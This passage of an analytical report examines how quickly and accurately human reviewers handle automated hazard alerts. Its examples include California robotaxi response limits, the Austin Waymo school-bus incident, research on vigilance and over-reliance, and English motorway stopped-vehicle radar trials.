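| California telephone line: 30 seconds | Official calls | Remote operator picks up |
| California voice device: 30 seconds | Official makes a request | Official reaches a remote operator |
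| California area message: 2 minutes | Company receives the message | Company directs its fleet |

All of these time limits end before the danger is over. A call that just meets both the 15-second and the 64-second limits takes 79 seconds to reach a fire crew, which still has to get to the fire. In California, a robotaxi could still be in front of a fire station after the company had met both the 30-second and the two-minute limits. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' press release *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) states that vehicles already inside a restricted area must leave, but gives no deadline.

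The Californian limits also apply only to communications from emergency officials, not to a vehicle's own request for remote assistance. A company could therefore meet all three limits while its cars wait at dark junctions for an agent to answer.

The section gives no percentile for the 30-second limit either, so, read literally, the limit applies to every call. When calls arrive at random, no finite number of operators can guarantee that, although a well-staffed line could come very close. The state would do better to publish the share of calls it expects companies to answer in time, along with a separate limit for major emergencies, when a late answer does the most harm.

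### Custom or hazard analysis?

The emergency-call figures appear to be based mainly on custom. NENA's *New Call-Processing Standard Now Available* says that NENA worked with NFPA and APCO, another professional body, to harmonise their standards, and calls the new answering times the most notable change. Agreement between the three bodies makes centres easier to compare, but it doesn't show that waiting 20 seconds instead of 15 puts a caller in danger.

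NFPA's research affiliate later studied whether the times in NFPA 1225, the current standard, were reasonable, according to the recruitment notice *Participants Sought for Call Answering & Event Processing Times Survey*. NFPA Journal (2023) reported that few centres seemed able to meet them and that no scientific evidence showed that those specific times were vital to adequate performance. Fuller, who analysed 1.2 million records for the study, warned that unreasonable targets could divert money from ambulances and fire engines.

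A target set by custom can still be useful for planning. The Los Angeles police (LAPD, 2026) put an average of 332 emergency calls an hour into an Erlang calculator and found that they need 100 operators over a 24-hour period to answer 90% within 15 seconds. The calculation would work just as well with a target of 25 seconds, so a city can use it to work out how many operators a target requires, but not to choose the target.

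California's 30-second limit has a clearer origin in experience. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), legislators passed the underlying law in 2024 in response to concerns from San Francisco's public safety officials. The paper gives no derivation of the figure. A short limit is plainly better than the 53 minutes one dispatcher spent on hold during the city's power cut, but that comparison would support a limit of 15 or 60 seconds just as well.

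EN 50518, the European standard for centres that monitor fire and burglar alarms, ties response-time targets to the type of danger, with shorter times for fires and hold-ups than for burglaries. Transport operators often know a vehicle's speed and position, so they could go further and calculate a separate deadline for each alert.

### Acknowledging is not deciding

A useful alert record includes at least four times: when the machine detected the hazard, when a reviewer opened the alert, when the reviewer decided, and when the action took effect. Reviewers usually acknowledge an alert when they open it. A target based on acknowledgement would have rewarded the Washington Metro staff who cleared track-circuit alarms without following them up.

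Measuring response time up to the decision helps, but it gives reviewers a reason to dismiss difficult alerts. A reviewer who has 30 seconds and is still unsure after 25 can dismiss the alert with one click, but confirming it may mean checking a second camera and telephoning a train crew, which will take the reviewer past the deadline. If the company counts either answer as a timely decision and never checks it, dismissing the alert is the easiest way to meet the target.

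The loss from hurrying reviewers can be large. Suppose that a missed hazard costs 10,000 units, as before, and that time pressure makes reviewers dismiss one more of the 95 real hazards in the example. If hurrying saves 20 seconds on each of the 1,094 alerts, it saves about six hours in total. At 2 units per 30-second review, that time is worth about 1,500 units, far less than the 10,000 lost through the missed hazard.

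One remedy is to let an unsure reviewer take a temporary precaution, such as setting a lower speed limit. This should stop the response clock, since the precaution protects people while the review continues. Deadlines then remain useful without forcing reviewers to answer yes or no in every doubtful case. A second person can also check a random sample of quick dismissals.

Response-time targets can also mislead if the wrong alerts are counted. The Utah Communications Authority's emergency-call standards forbid centres to manipulate their call counts, for example by adding calls to ordinary ten-digit numbers or having staff place non-emergency calls to 911. A control room could similarly improve its figures by counting duplicate alerts that take a second to close.

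Leaving out unanswered alerts would distort the figures in the other direction. Los Angeles police received 2,948,076 emergency calls in 2024 and answered 2,400,789, so about 19% went unanswered. Some callers presumably hung up because they had waited too long, and a centre that timed only answered calls would miss those waits. A transport desk should likewise count an alert as late if the train passes or the vehicle drives off before anyone opens the alert.

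Many centres may not measure any of this. Berdan, a consultant who chaired the committee for NFPA's earlier standard, told NFPA Journal that he could probably count on one hand the agencies that track call-answering compliance.

### Choosing the default action

If the time for review runs out without an answer, the system takes a default action, which may be to carry on as before. Designers need to choose this action before the alert arrives.

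| Default action | Where it may suit | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A train with a possible obstacle ahead | The vehicle blocks a road, a crossing or a rescue |
| Slow | A hazard that is some distance away or hard to locate | Faster traffic may run into the vehicle |
| Warn the public | A stopped car that drivers can avoid | People ignore the warning or see it too late |
| Escalate to someone else | A developing fault with minutes to spare | The second person is busy with the same surge |
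| Carry on | A very unlikely hazard, or a dangerous place to stop | A real hazard gets no response |

A timeout usually adds no evidence about whether the hazard is real, so the choice between acting and carrying on depends on the same losses as before. The typical alert in the example has an 8.7% chance of being real. If a missed hazard causes a loss of 10,000 units and a needless action a loss of 100, the average loss is about 870 for carrying on and about 91 for acting, so the system should act.

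Now suppose the vehicle is on a narrow street near a hospital, where a needless stop would mean a loss of 1,000 units because it could delay an ambulance. Acting now has an average loss of about 910, so carrying on is slightly better. The threshold for acting has risen from a 1% to a 9% chance of a real hazard, although the detector has not changed. A single default for a whole fleet will therefore be wrong in some places.

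One robotaxi waiting at a junction may cause a short delay, but 50 waiting at once can close off a district and keep emergency crews from reaching any of them. A company should therefore test its default action for the case where alerts from the whole fleet go unanswered together. It should also consider whether a surge in alerts has a common cause, such as a software fault, that makes each one less likely to be real.

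Escalation works only if the next person still has time to act. With half an hour available, a railroad could send an unopened bearing alert to a supervisor after five minutes and message the crew automatically after ten. Norfolk Southern's procedure had no such step. Calling a supervisor would help little when only 40 seconds are available, because the supervisor would need most of that time to understand the screen.

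### When stopping makes things worse

Driverless-vehicle engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable, stopped state that a vehicle seeks when it cannot continue its trip. The name can mislead because the risk depends on where the vehicle stops. For example, a robotaxi that stops in a live motorway lane creates the kind of hazard that stopped-vehicle radar is designed to detect.

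According to the California State Assembly, San Francisco's transportation authority said in January 2023 that unplanned robotaxi stops had obstructed traffic for minutes to hours. The authority thought the known cases were probably a fraction of the total, since most reports came late at night, when few people were around to notice. In *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026), the National Association of City Transportation Officials asked the federal government for new guidance because first responders cannot always move driverless vehicles quickly from emergency scenes. Texas is also introducing licensing and emergency-plan requirements after robotaxis blocked first responders, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

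Pulling over is a reasonable default after many faults and is often better than stopping in the lane, but it can also cause harm. In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi struck her and stopped, then tried to pull out of traffic and dragged her about 20 feet. After hitting a person, the vehicle should have stayed still until someone established where she was.

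California leaves much of this choice to the companies. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires each applicant to describe how its vehicles react to conditions they cannot handle. The listed reactions include handing control to a remote driver, reaching a minimal risk condition, moving a safe distance from active lanes, and continuing to a place where the vehicle can make a controlled stop. The applicant must also explain how the vehicle will stop safely if the driving system fails, including how it will move clear of active lanes where practicable. This flexibility is sensible because no single action suits every road, but it makes safety depend on how closely the department examines the descriptions.

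Someone at the scene also needs a way to override the default action. Under California's law, the remote operator must be able to immobilise the vehicle, let an emergency official move it, or make it move as the official directs. A firefighter can then have the vehicle moved out of a fire engine's way, even if its software would otherwise keep it stopped.

The state's new reports should show some of the consequences. Companies must record how many minutes an immobilised vehicle stood before a human driver, at the scene or remote, moved it, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on rail tracks. However, a stop counts as an immobilisation only if someone has to retrieve or drive the vehicle, so a robotaxi that blocks a lane for ten minutes while it waits for a remote agent, then drives away by itself, does not count. Most of the long stops in the San Francisco power cut ended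 that way. If companies had to record every long wait in a live lane, the state would learn much more about whether they answer their vehicles in time.

### Acting first and reviewing afterwards

If reviewers miss the deadline too often, the machine should act first and a person should then confirm or cancel the action. This works best when the first action is safe and easy to reverse, and causes little disruption compared with the harm it may prevent.

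For example, suppose the software orders the driver to slow from 100 to 40 km/h as soon as the detector registers the tree. The message and the driver's response take the same 20 seconds as before, then the train brakes for about 24 seconds and continues at 40 km/h. At that speed it needs less than 90 metres to stop. Even with another 20 seconds set aside for a second message to the driver, the reviewer has 124 seconds instead of 40 to decide whether to stop the train completely.

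If the tree turns out to be a shadow and the reviewer cancels the order after a minute, the train loses about 45 seconds, assuming it speeds up again at 0.3 m/s². That delay seems small compared with the benefit of tripling the time available. But acting first still requires a reasonably good detector, because if it raised false alerts several times on every journey, the delays would add up and drivers might start to doubt the orders.

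An emergency stop is harder to justify as a first action, particularly in fast traffic, because another vehicle could hit the stopping vehicle from behind before a reviewer cancels the stop, even if that takes only two seconds. The machine may still have to brake hard if it detects a person in the road with high confidence. When the evidence is weaker, a gentler action can leave time for review without creating a second danger.

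The designer also has to decide what happens if the reviewer never responds to the first action. A train should normally stay at the lower speed until someone cancels the restriction, because a missing response then causes only delay. But a vehicle stopped in a live lane is in danger for as long as it stays there, so after a short time it should look for a safer place to stop, unless it has hit someone or a person tells it to stay.

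These rules have to work without a connection to the control room. California requires companies to monitor the link to each vehicle continuously, using a redundant network, and to describe what the vehicle can do if the link fails or deteriorates. The timer that triggers the default action should therefore run on the vehicle. If it ran only in the control room, a lost connection could block both the reviewer's answer and the instruction to take the default action.

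## How accurately reviewers judge alerts

A reviewer can answer within seconds and still be wrong. In Austin on 12 January 2026, a remote agent incorrectly answered "No", which led a Waymo vehicle to drive past a school bus that was loading children.

### The "No" in Austin

The bus had stopped in daylight and clear weather, on a street with two lanes each way and no central divide. According to the NTSB, the Waymo vehicle was coming the other way and was the first to stop. Three cars then passed the bus on the bus's side of the road, and a fourth passed while the Waymo vehicle waited for the agent's answer. The car behind the Waymo vehicle later followed it past the bus.

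The NTSB's notice gives no probable cause, although School Bus Fleet headlined its 2026 article *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it may not appear before 2027.

The notice also leaves out what the agent could see. A still picture might have caught the bus's strobing red lights between flashes, but it should have shown the stop arms. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether a slow connection gave the agent an outdated picture. A delay seems unlikely to explain the agent's answer, because the signals were on before the vehicle sent its question and the arms were still out when it drove past. Even a picture several seconds old should have shown them.

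The wording of the prompt, "is this a school bus with active signals?", may have contributed. It combines two questions, whether the object is a school bus and whether its signals are on, so a "No" doesn't show which part the agent disputed. Separate questions would have shown this. Agents also need a way to report a poor view, and the NTSB doesn't say whether the screen offered one.

Every company that replied to Markey said its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but his office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this. Waymo's McNamara writes that the software is designed to reject unsafe path suggestions, and gives the example of a vehicle that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was approaching. A vehicle can check a suggested path against its own sensors, but checking the answer to a question it sent because its software was unsure is much harder.

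The software could still treat the answer as evidence instead of an instruction. Suppose it gives a 90% chance that the signals are on, and that agents answer such questions wrongly 5% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are on is

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.32

The vehicle should stay where it is, because there is nearly a one-in-three chance that children are boarding. If a missed hazard is 100 times as bad as a needless wait, a single "No" from the agent would justify driving on only if the agent were wrong less than once in 900 answers. The vehicle could send the question to a second agent or wait for the bus to leave.

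An earlier software fault had the same visible result, though no person had given a wrong answer. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes vehicles that stopped for a school bus and then set off again because the software determined that they were blocking the bus. Waymo linked 12 citations to this behaviour and had updated every affected vehicle by 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the agent answered "No". The update did not protect the vehicle from a reviewer's mistake.

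Nobody yet knows why the agent was wrong, but psychologists have studied several ways that attentive, trained people misjudge what is on a screen.

### Attention falls within half an hour

In 1948 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth published an experiment on wartime radar watching. Volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial one step a second, and had to press a key whenever it jumped two steps, which it did occasionally. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that. Most of the decline in accuracy came early, so a shorter shift would not have prevented it, but frequent breaks might have.

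Mackworth's signals lasted an instant, whereas an alert usually stays on the screen until someone responds to it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction between vigilance experiments and medical screening, where the image remains visible until the expert moves on. Motorway operators also have an audible alarm, and Waymo's agents only answer requests. The decline in vigilance probably matters most for someone who must notice a silent change in a long list, as the East Palestine analyst had to.

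### Rare targets

People also miss things in pictures they can study for as long as they like. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in images resembling X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later experiments that found the same pattern with driving hazards, moving displays and mammograms. Training doesn't remove this pattern. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that it affects radiologists and airport security officers as well as drivers.

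Researchers have proposed several reasons why people miss rare targets. A person who keeps answering "nothing there" can fall into a rhythm and give that answer before finishing the search, which *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* calls a motor response bias. A button that lets reviewers take back their last answer may catch some of these slips, but it won't help a reviewer who never noticed the target. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, examined how often 60 volunteers' thoughts drifted as they searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They concluded that drifting attention was the main reason for missing the rare ones.

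This effect complicates the choice of a threshold, because a more sensitive detector also makes real hazards rarer among the alerts. The table compares the imaginary detector from earlier with a more sensitive one, assuming reviewers miss targets at about the rates in Wolfe's experiment.

| | Original detector | More sensitive detector |
|---|---|---|
| Real hazards that raise an alert, out of 100 | 95 | 99 |
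| All alerts | 1,094 | 9,900 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 8.7% | 1% |
| Real hazards the reviewer misses | 16% | 30% |
| Real hazards that lead to action | 80 | 69 |

The more sensitive detector catches four more hazards, but 11 fewer hazards lead to action. Reviewers also have nine times as many alerts to check. The exact miss rates would differ in a control room, but an engineer who assumes that reviewers are equally accurate at every threshold will probably set the threshold too low.

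Operators can misjudge alerts even when few are false. In the English camera trial, most alerts were correct but few concerned live lanes, so an operator could get used to alerts about refuge areas and maintenance vans and misread one about a car in danger.

### Distrust after false alerts

False alerts can also change whether people respond at all. James Bliss and colleagues (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were genuine, depending on the group. For about nine in ten students, the share of alarms they responded to roughly matched the share that were genuine. Most of the rest responded to nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

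Matching responses to reliability in this way works badly. If a quarter of alarms are genuine and a reviewer who can't tell them apart answers a quarter of them, three quarters of the real emergencies get no response. When a missed hazard does far more harm than an unnecessary check, the reviewer should check every alarm, even though most are false. The Washington Metro staff had gone beyond matching and routinely did not follow up track-circuit alarms.

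Christopher Wickens and colleagues (2009) found a different result in air traffic control. They examined radar tracks and controllers' actions around 495 alerts that warned of aircraft getting too close to each other. About 45% of the alerts were false, ranging from 28% to 58% across control centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that they ignored true ones or responded more slowly. Controllers had often already changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

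The most likely explanation for the difference is that the controllers could see a conflict developing on their own displays, so ignoring a false alert was often a sound judgement. Bliss's students had little information except the alarm's record. Controllers may also have found false alerts easier to forgive, since two aircraft on converging paths look dangerous even if they later turn away. In addition, more than half of the air traffic control alerts were true, compared with fewer than one in ten from the imaginary detector.

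The finding is encouraging for motorway operators, who can check a radar alert on camera, but less so for railway analysts, who have only temperature readings and cannot look at the bearing. It comes from observing ordinary work, so differences between the centres other than their false alerts could have affected it.

### Accepting the machine's suggestion

People can also trust a machine too much. Linda Skitka and colleagues (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid and some without. The gauges showed the correct information throughout. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who relied on the gauges alone. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, the students followed it about 65% of the time.

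Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010) reviewed this and related research. They concluded that over-reliance affects experts as well as beginners, that instructions and training do not prevent it, and that it also occurs in teams. People are most likely to stop monitoring an automatic system properly when other tasks compete for their attention, so careful checking is hard to rely on in a busy control room.

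Experience seems to help. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group was right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group was right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong, so a wrong suggestion still nearly halved their accuracy.

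Over-reliance doesn't obviously explain the Austin case, because the vehicle had stopped and the agent's answer contradicted that caution. The rare-target effect is a better explanation if most prompts about school buses concern parked buses or other large yellow vehicles, but Waymo hasn't published figures on this.

### Can the pair do better than either alone?

Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations. This conflicts with how companies often present human review, as an extra layer of safety, which suggests that a person and a machine together should outperform either one. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people made decisions, such as classifying a case, while tasks where they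 created something, such as text, showed larger gains.

When people were more accurate than the machine on their own, adding its advice usually improved the results, presumably because they could tell when to ignore it. When the machine was more accurate, people tended to overrule it in the wrong cases and made the results worse.

A particular control room may differ from this average. A motorway operator with a camera has information that the radar lacks, so the two together should do better than the radar alone. A person who looks at the same blurred image as the software, with no extra context and less time, may only add mistakes. A company can check whether its reviewers help by recording three decisions for a sample of alerts (the software's, the reviewer's without seeing the software's, and the joint one) and comparing each with what was there.

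How a company divides the work between people and software also matters. In a Swedish breast-screening trial that Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025, two radiologists examined each woman's images in one group, as usual. In the other group, software scored the images and marked suspicious areas, then sent the riskiest images to two radiologists and the rest to one. Among nearly 106,000 women, radiologists with the software detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% fewer readings. The trial shows that software can help people by directing their effort to the cases most likely to need it, but it can't show that the combination beat the software, because in no group did software decide alone.

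### Planted test items

Airports insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and tell the screener afterwards that the item was a test. This makes targets less rare, keeps screeners alert and measures how many they miss. A control room could also add recorded hazards to its queue, as long as the software prevents a correct answer from closing a real lane.

The evidence that planting images improves detection is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried. Forcing people to answer more slowly did not help, nor did adding a common kind of target to help people find the rare kind. Only bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, increased detection of rare ones, but they also increased false alarms. So planted images of stopped cars may do little to help an operator notice fallen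 cargo.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted items gave no better sensitivity than having two people screen every case. Double screening is a demanding comparison because it doubles the work. If 1 alert in 100 is real, a control room needs to add only ten planted items per 100 alerts to raise the share of targets to 10%.

Planted items may be worthwhile even if they lead the reviewer to confirm more false alerts. Suppose that with planted items the reviewer misses 10% of real hazards instead of 16%, but confirms 5% of false alerts instead of 2%. Across the original detector's 1,094 alerts, that would mean about six more real hazards found and 30 more needless actions. At the illustrative costs used earlier, finding those hazards would save about 57,000 units, and the needless actions would cost 3,000.

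Measurement is a stronger reason to plant items, because a company needs to know how often reviewers miss real hazards to set its upper threshold. Waymo's team leads check a sample of each agent's sessions, according to McNamara, and Tesla (2026) describes random audits of help requests. However, a random sample of 100 alerts from the original detector contains only about nine real hazards, too few to estimate a miss rate, whereas every planted hazard tests whether the reviewer catches it. The estimate for one person is still rough. A reviewer who misses 5 of 50 planted hazards has a measured miss rate of 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 22%. If a team has the same measured rate over 500 planted hazards, the range narrows to about 8% to 13%.

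Waymo already trains its agents on recordings of real events. It could also send them some of those recordings as tests during live shifts, including recordings of school buses with their stop arms out. It should pause the tests during a surge, when each one would delay help for a vehicle that needs it.

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports gains from strengthening people's own motivation and from giving them false feedback. False feedback would be hard to use in a control room, because reviewers who discovered that their employer had misled them about their results might stop believing accurate feedback too.

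### Why two reviewers share mistakes

If each of two reviewers misses 10% of real hazards and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same hazard only 1% of the time. But their mistakes are probably related, because two people looking at the same image face the same glare, camera angle and missing detail. They have also usually had the same training, and both expect most alerts to be false.

Suppose glare hides 5% of hazards completely. Each reviewer misses all of those and about 5.3% of the rest, which again makes 10% in total. Now both reviewers miss

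0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² = 0.053

or 5.3% of all hazards, five times as many as the simple calculation predicts. In general, if each misses a share m and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

Here ρ is about 0.47. A third or fourth reviewer would hardly help, because reviewers can't find a hazard that the image doesn't show. A second camera could help by capturing hazards that the first one misses.

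Wolfe and colleagues tried having two people search for rare targets together, but this did not increase detection. Partners who can see or hear each other's answers may also defer to one another, so a second reviewer should answer before learning what the first one said.

How the reviewers' answers are combined matters as much as whether they are independent. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* describes a process in which software on the school buses' cameras flags possible violations by drivers, a contractor's staff filter the footage, and school police decide whether to issue a citation. The police can reject a weak case, but they never see a real violation that the contractor discarded. This suits fines, where it is important not to penalise innocent drivers. For a live hazard, it is usually safer to act if either reviewer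 says the alert is real. That finds more hazards than using one reviewer, but nearly doubles the needless actions if the reviewers' false confirmations are unrelated.

Double review also slows responses. In the earlier example of two reviewers sharing 60 alerts an hour, having both check every alert would raise the average wait from 11 seconds to almost two minutes, not counting the time to resolve disagreements. A second review is therefore better reserved for cases where it could make the most difference, such as when a reviewer dismisses an alert that the detector scored highly. The exchange in Austin would probably have qualified, since the vehicle had already stopped for the bus.

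### Breaks, evidence and an "unsure" answer

European aviation rules normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous image review, followed by at least 10 minutes away from the images. This limit is consistent with Mackworth's finding that attention falls early. Tesla's remote operators get two 15-minute breaks and a half-hour lunch in each shift. They can stop if they report fatigue, and Tesla says its software also detects inattention. Waymo lets agents log out whenever they are tired and automatically passes their tasks to others. These practices are sensible, but neither company has published results showing how they affect accuracy. Tired people are poor judges of their own tiredness, so a fixed rotation seems safer than letting each agent decide when to stop.

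Limiting the number of alerts each reviewer handles should also reduce over-reliance, because competing tasks make over-reliance worse. The limit should cover short bursts as well as the hourly average.

Another remedy is to show the reviewer the evidence before the AI's assessment. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this with 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the suggestion, while others had to wait for it or request it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than giving an explanation with the suggestion did, but people liked them less. In a control room, the operator could look at the camera picture, record a judgement and only then see the detector's score. The software could then send disagreements to a second person. Hiding the score permanently would waste useful information if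 the score is well calibrated.

A reviewer may also still be unsure after seeing all the evidence. The case for an "unsure" button is based more on arithmetic than on trials. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 5% chance that a bus's signals are on. If driving past a loading bus causes an average loss of 1,000 units and waiting causes a loss of 5, answering "No" has an average loss of 50. The reviewer should therefore answer "No" only when the chance is below 0.5%, and few people could judge so small a chance from a video feed. "Unsure" should make the vehicle wait and request another view or another reviewer.

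Reviewers will use the "unsure" button only if it doesn't count against them. Waymo measures agents on correctness and handling time, and McNamara writes that agents who make a mistake are instantly decertified until they complete more training. That gives them a strong reason to avoid wrong answers, but a target for handling time could discourage them from taking a second look. Reviewers could also use "unsure" to pass on difficult work, so a company should compare how often different reviewers choose it on the same planted items. Someone who answers "unsure" to clear pictures needs training. If everyone is unsure about a picture, there is probably a problem with the camera or the question.

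## Reviewer workload against missed events: the record on English motorways

Ten years of measurements from English motorway control rooms cover the work that alerts create for operators and, less completely, the stopped vehicles that raised no alert. Most experiments on attention and trust, by contrast, use simulated tasks and last an hour or two.

The radar covers "all lane running" motorways, where the old hard shoulder carries traffic and a driver in trouble has to reach an emergency area. In heavy traffic, a stopped car soon causes a queue, and a separate system detects the queue and slows approaching vehicles. At night there may be no queue, and fast traffic can reach the car without warning. Highways England wanted the radar mainly for those quiet hours, according to the evaluation it commissioned, *Stationary Vehicle Detection System (SVD) Monitoring* (Tyler, Simpson and Hoose, 2016).

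### From radar to patrol

The table combines the times that Tyler and colleagues measured with the targets in the *First Annual Assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2022) by the Office of Rail and Road, the regulator that holds National Highways to account.

| Step | Who or what acts | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the stopped vehicle | Radar and software | 12 seconds in the trial; the limit is 20 |
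| Show the alert | Software | Under 1 second |
| Display "report of obstruction" on signs | Software (added after the trial) | Automatic |
| Check the camera and classify the alert | Operator | 50 seconds on average in the trial; the later target is 95% within 90 seconds |
| Close the lane with signals | Operator | Target of 3 minutes after the check |
| Reach the vehicle | Traffic officer | Target of 10 minutes on average |

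The ten-minute target applies where emergency areas are more than a mile apart. Traffic officers first met it in September 2022, with an average of 9 minutes 49 seconds. The Office of Rail and Road's *Second annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2023) reports that the average had stayed under ten minutes since then. Until the officer arrives, drivers in a live lane depend on the signs and signals, and only an operator can close the lane.

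The radar's main advantage is that it starts this sequence earlier. Tyler and colleagues compared it with a sample of live-lane breakdowns on another part of the M25 and estimated that it detected breakdowns 16 minutes sooner on average.

### The M25 trial

From December 2015 to February 2016, 27 radar units covered 13 km of the M25 south of London. In 57 days they raised 3,346 alerts, or 59 a day. Tyler and colleagues used camera footage and control room logs to check the alerts. Their full results show that they classified 2,925, of which 2,673 (91.4%) were true. Their summary gives the total as 2,292, which is impossible because it is lower than the number of true alerts.

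| What the evaluators found | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in an emergency area | 1,596 | 54.6% |
| Repeat of an earlier alert | 456 | 15.6% |
| Vehicle stopped in a live lane | 284 | 9.7% |
| Vehicle on a service-area slip road | 238 | 8.1% |
| Maintenance or congestion | 99 | 3.4% |
| False alert | 252 | 8.6% |

Only about five alerts a day were new reports of a vehicle in a live lane, although some repeat alerts may have been about a vehicle still stuck there. As in the camera trial described earlier, a high share of true alerts was a poor guide to how many needed urgent action.

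The false-alert share was also higher between 8 pm and 6 am, when the radar mattered most, at 15.2% compared with less than 5% during the rest of the day.

Checking 59 alerts a day at 50 seconds each takes about 49 minutes. That is manageable for 13 km, but a control room covers far more road. In a later check on warning signs, the Office of Rail and Road counted 1,719 alarms from two control centres over two 24-hour periods. If both centres supplied data for both periods, each received an average of about 430 alarms a day, which would take roughly six hours to check at 50 seconds each.

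Tyler and colleagues suggested several ways to reduce reviewers' workload. Leaving out emergency areas, slip roads and stops of less than 30 seconds would have cut the daily total from 59 alerts to about 25. Waiting 30 seconds instead of 12, however, would have removed only two or three alerts a day and left every driver stopped in a live lane unprotected for another 18 seconds. Tuning the radar at a few trouble spots looked like a better option, because 11 of the 294 marker posts accounted for 72% of the false alerts with no visible cause.

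National Highways kept the alerts from emergency areas but labelled them separately, so operators can put alerts from live lanes first. This seems better than deleting them, because stopping in an emergency area can still be dangerous. In a later study of 1,089 stops, a quarter of those in places of relative safety involved a manoeuvre that put other drivers at risk, such as swerving in from the second lane, according to the Office of Rail and Road's *Annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2025).

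### What 86.4% detection left out

Tyler and colleagues reviewed more than 1,700 hours of camera footage, covering the quiet hours of six days, to find the vehicles that the radar had missed. They found 294 stopped vehicles, of which the system had raised an alert for 192 (65.3%).

The reported detection rate of 86.4% counts 62 "allowable" misses as successes. Sixteen of the missed vehicles were outside the radar's range, one had stopped too briefly and five had stopped beside a vehicle that had already triggered an alert. The other 40 triggered no alert because operators or software had suppressed alerts there, for example during roadworks or after someone had set signals nearby.

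There are good reasons not to count those 62 vehicles as radar failures, but they shouldn't be counted as detections either. Excluding them gives a detection rate of 192 out of 232, or 82.8%, with a plausible range of about 78% to 88%. The trial therefore did not firmly establish that the system met its 80% requirement.

Rules that suppress alerts to spare operators unnecessary work hid 40 stopped vehicles, and the radar missed another 40 that it should have detected. Many of the suppressed stops were probably less dangerous, because drivers already had a warning or road workers were present. But during an earlier trial on the M62, operators sometimes left suppression on after the roadworks had finished. On-screen reminders helped with this on the M25.

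Seven of the radar's 40 failures happened in the blind spot beneath a radar unit. Tyler and colleagues thought that some drivers may choose to stop under a large gantry because they expect to be easier to see there. For this reason, they advised against mounting radar on gantries.

The evaluators estimated that the system missed between 0.6 and 1.2 live-lane stops a day, assuming that live lanes made up the same share of missed stops as of alerts. If drivers in live lanes do head for gantries, the true figure is higher.

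Operators believed that the system detected only 40% to 70% of stopped vehicles. Tyler and colleagues suggested that this was too pessimistic because operators often looked at the camera after a vehicle had left and took the alert to be false. That may be right, but 65% of the stopped vehicles in the footage triggered an alert, so the operators' estimate was reasonable if they were thinking of every stop on the road.

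### Alerts that cleared before anyone looked

The system cleared an alert automatically 60 seconds after the radar registered that the vehicle had gone. With only a flashing icon to attract attention, operators began to investigate 19.7% of alerts before this happened. After the control room added a sound, the share rose to 53.4%. (The two groups add up to more alerts than the system raised, so the percentages are approximate.)

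Most of the alerts that cleared themselves presumably concerned drivers who stopped briefly and moved on, but a car stopped in a fast lane is a hazard even if it leaves after two minutes. If operators missed live-lane alerts as often as other alerts, more than two live-lane stops a day ended without an operator checking them, at least twice as many as the radar failed to detect. On those figures, faster review could have prevented more missed events than a better radar.

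In just under 10% of incidents, the system also wrongly registered that the vehicle had left, so an alert could be cleared while the vehicle was still there. Tyler and colleagues therefore recommended that operators check cleared alerts too, which would add to their workload.

Operators in the M62 trial did much better, investigating 87% of alerts without any sound to prompt them. One person on each shift was responsible for the alerts, whereas on the M25 three people shared them alongside other work. The M62 operators also received only about a third as many alerts a day, so the trials can't separate the effect of clear responsibility from that of a lighter load. Either explanation is a reason not to add alerts to a busy desk and expect somebody to pick them up.

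The average check time of 50 seconds covers only the alerts that operators investigated and excludes those that cleared before anyone looked at them. A control room could therefore have a short average check time even if nobody looked at nearly half of its alerts.

### The national system falls short

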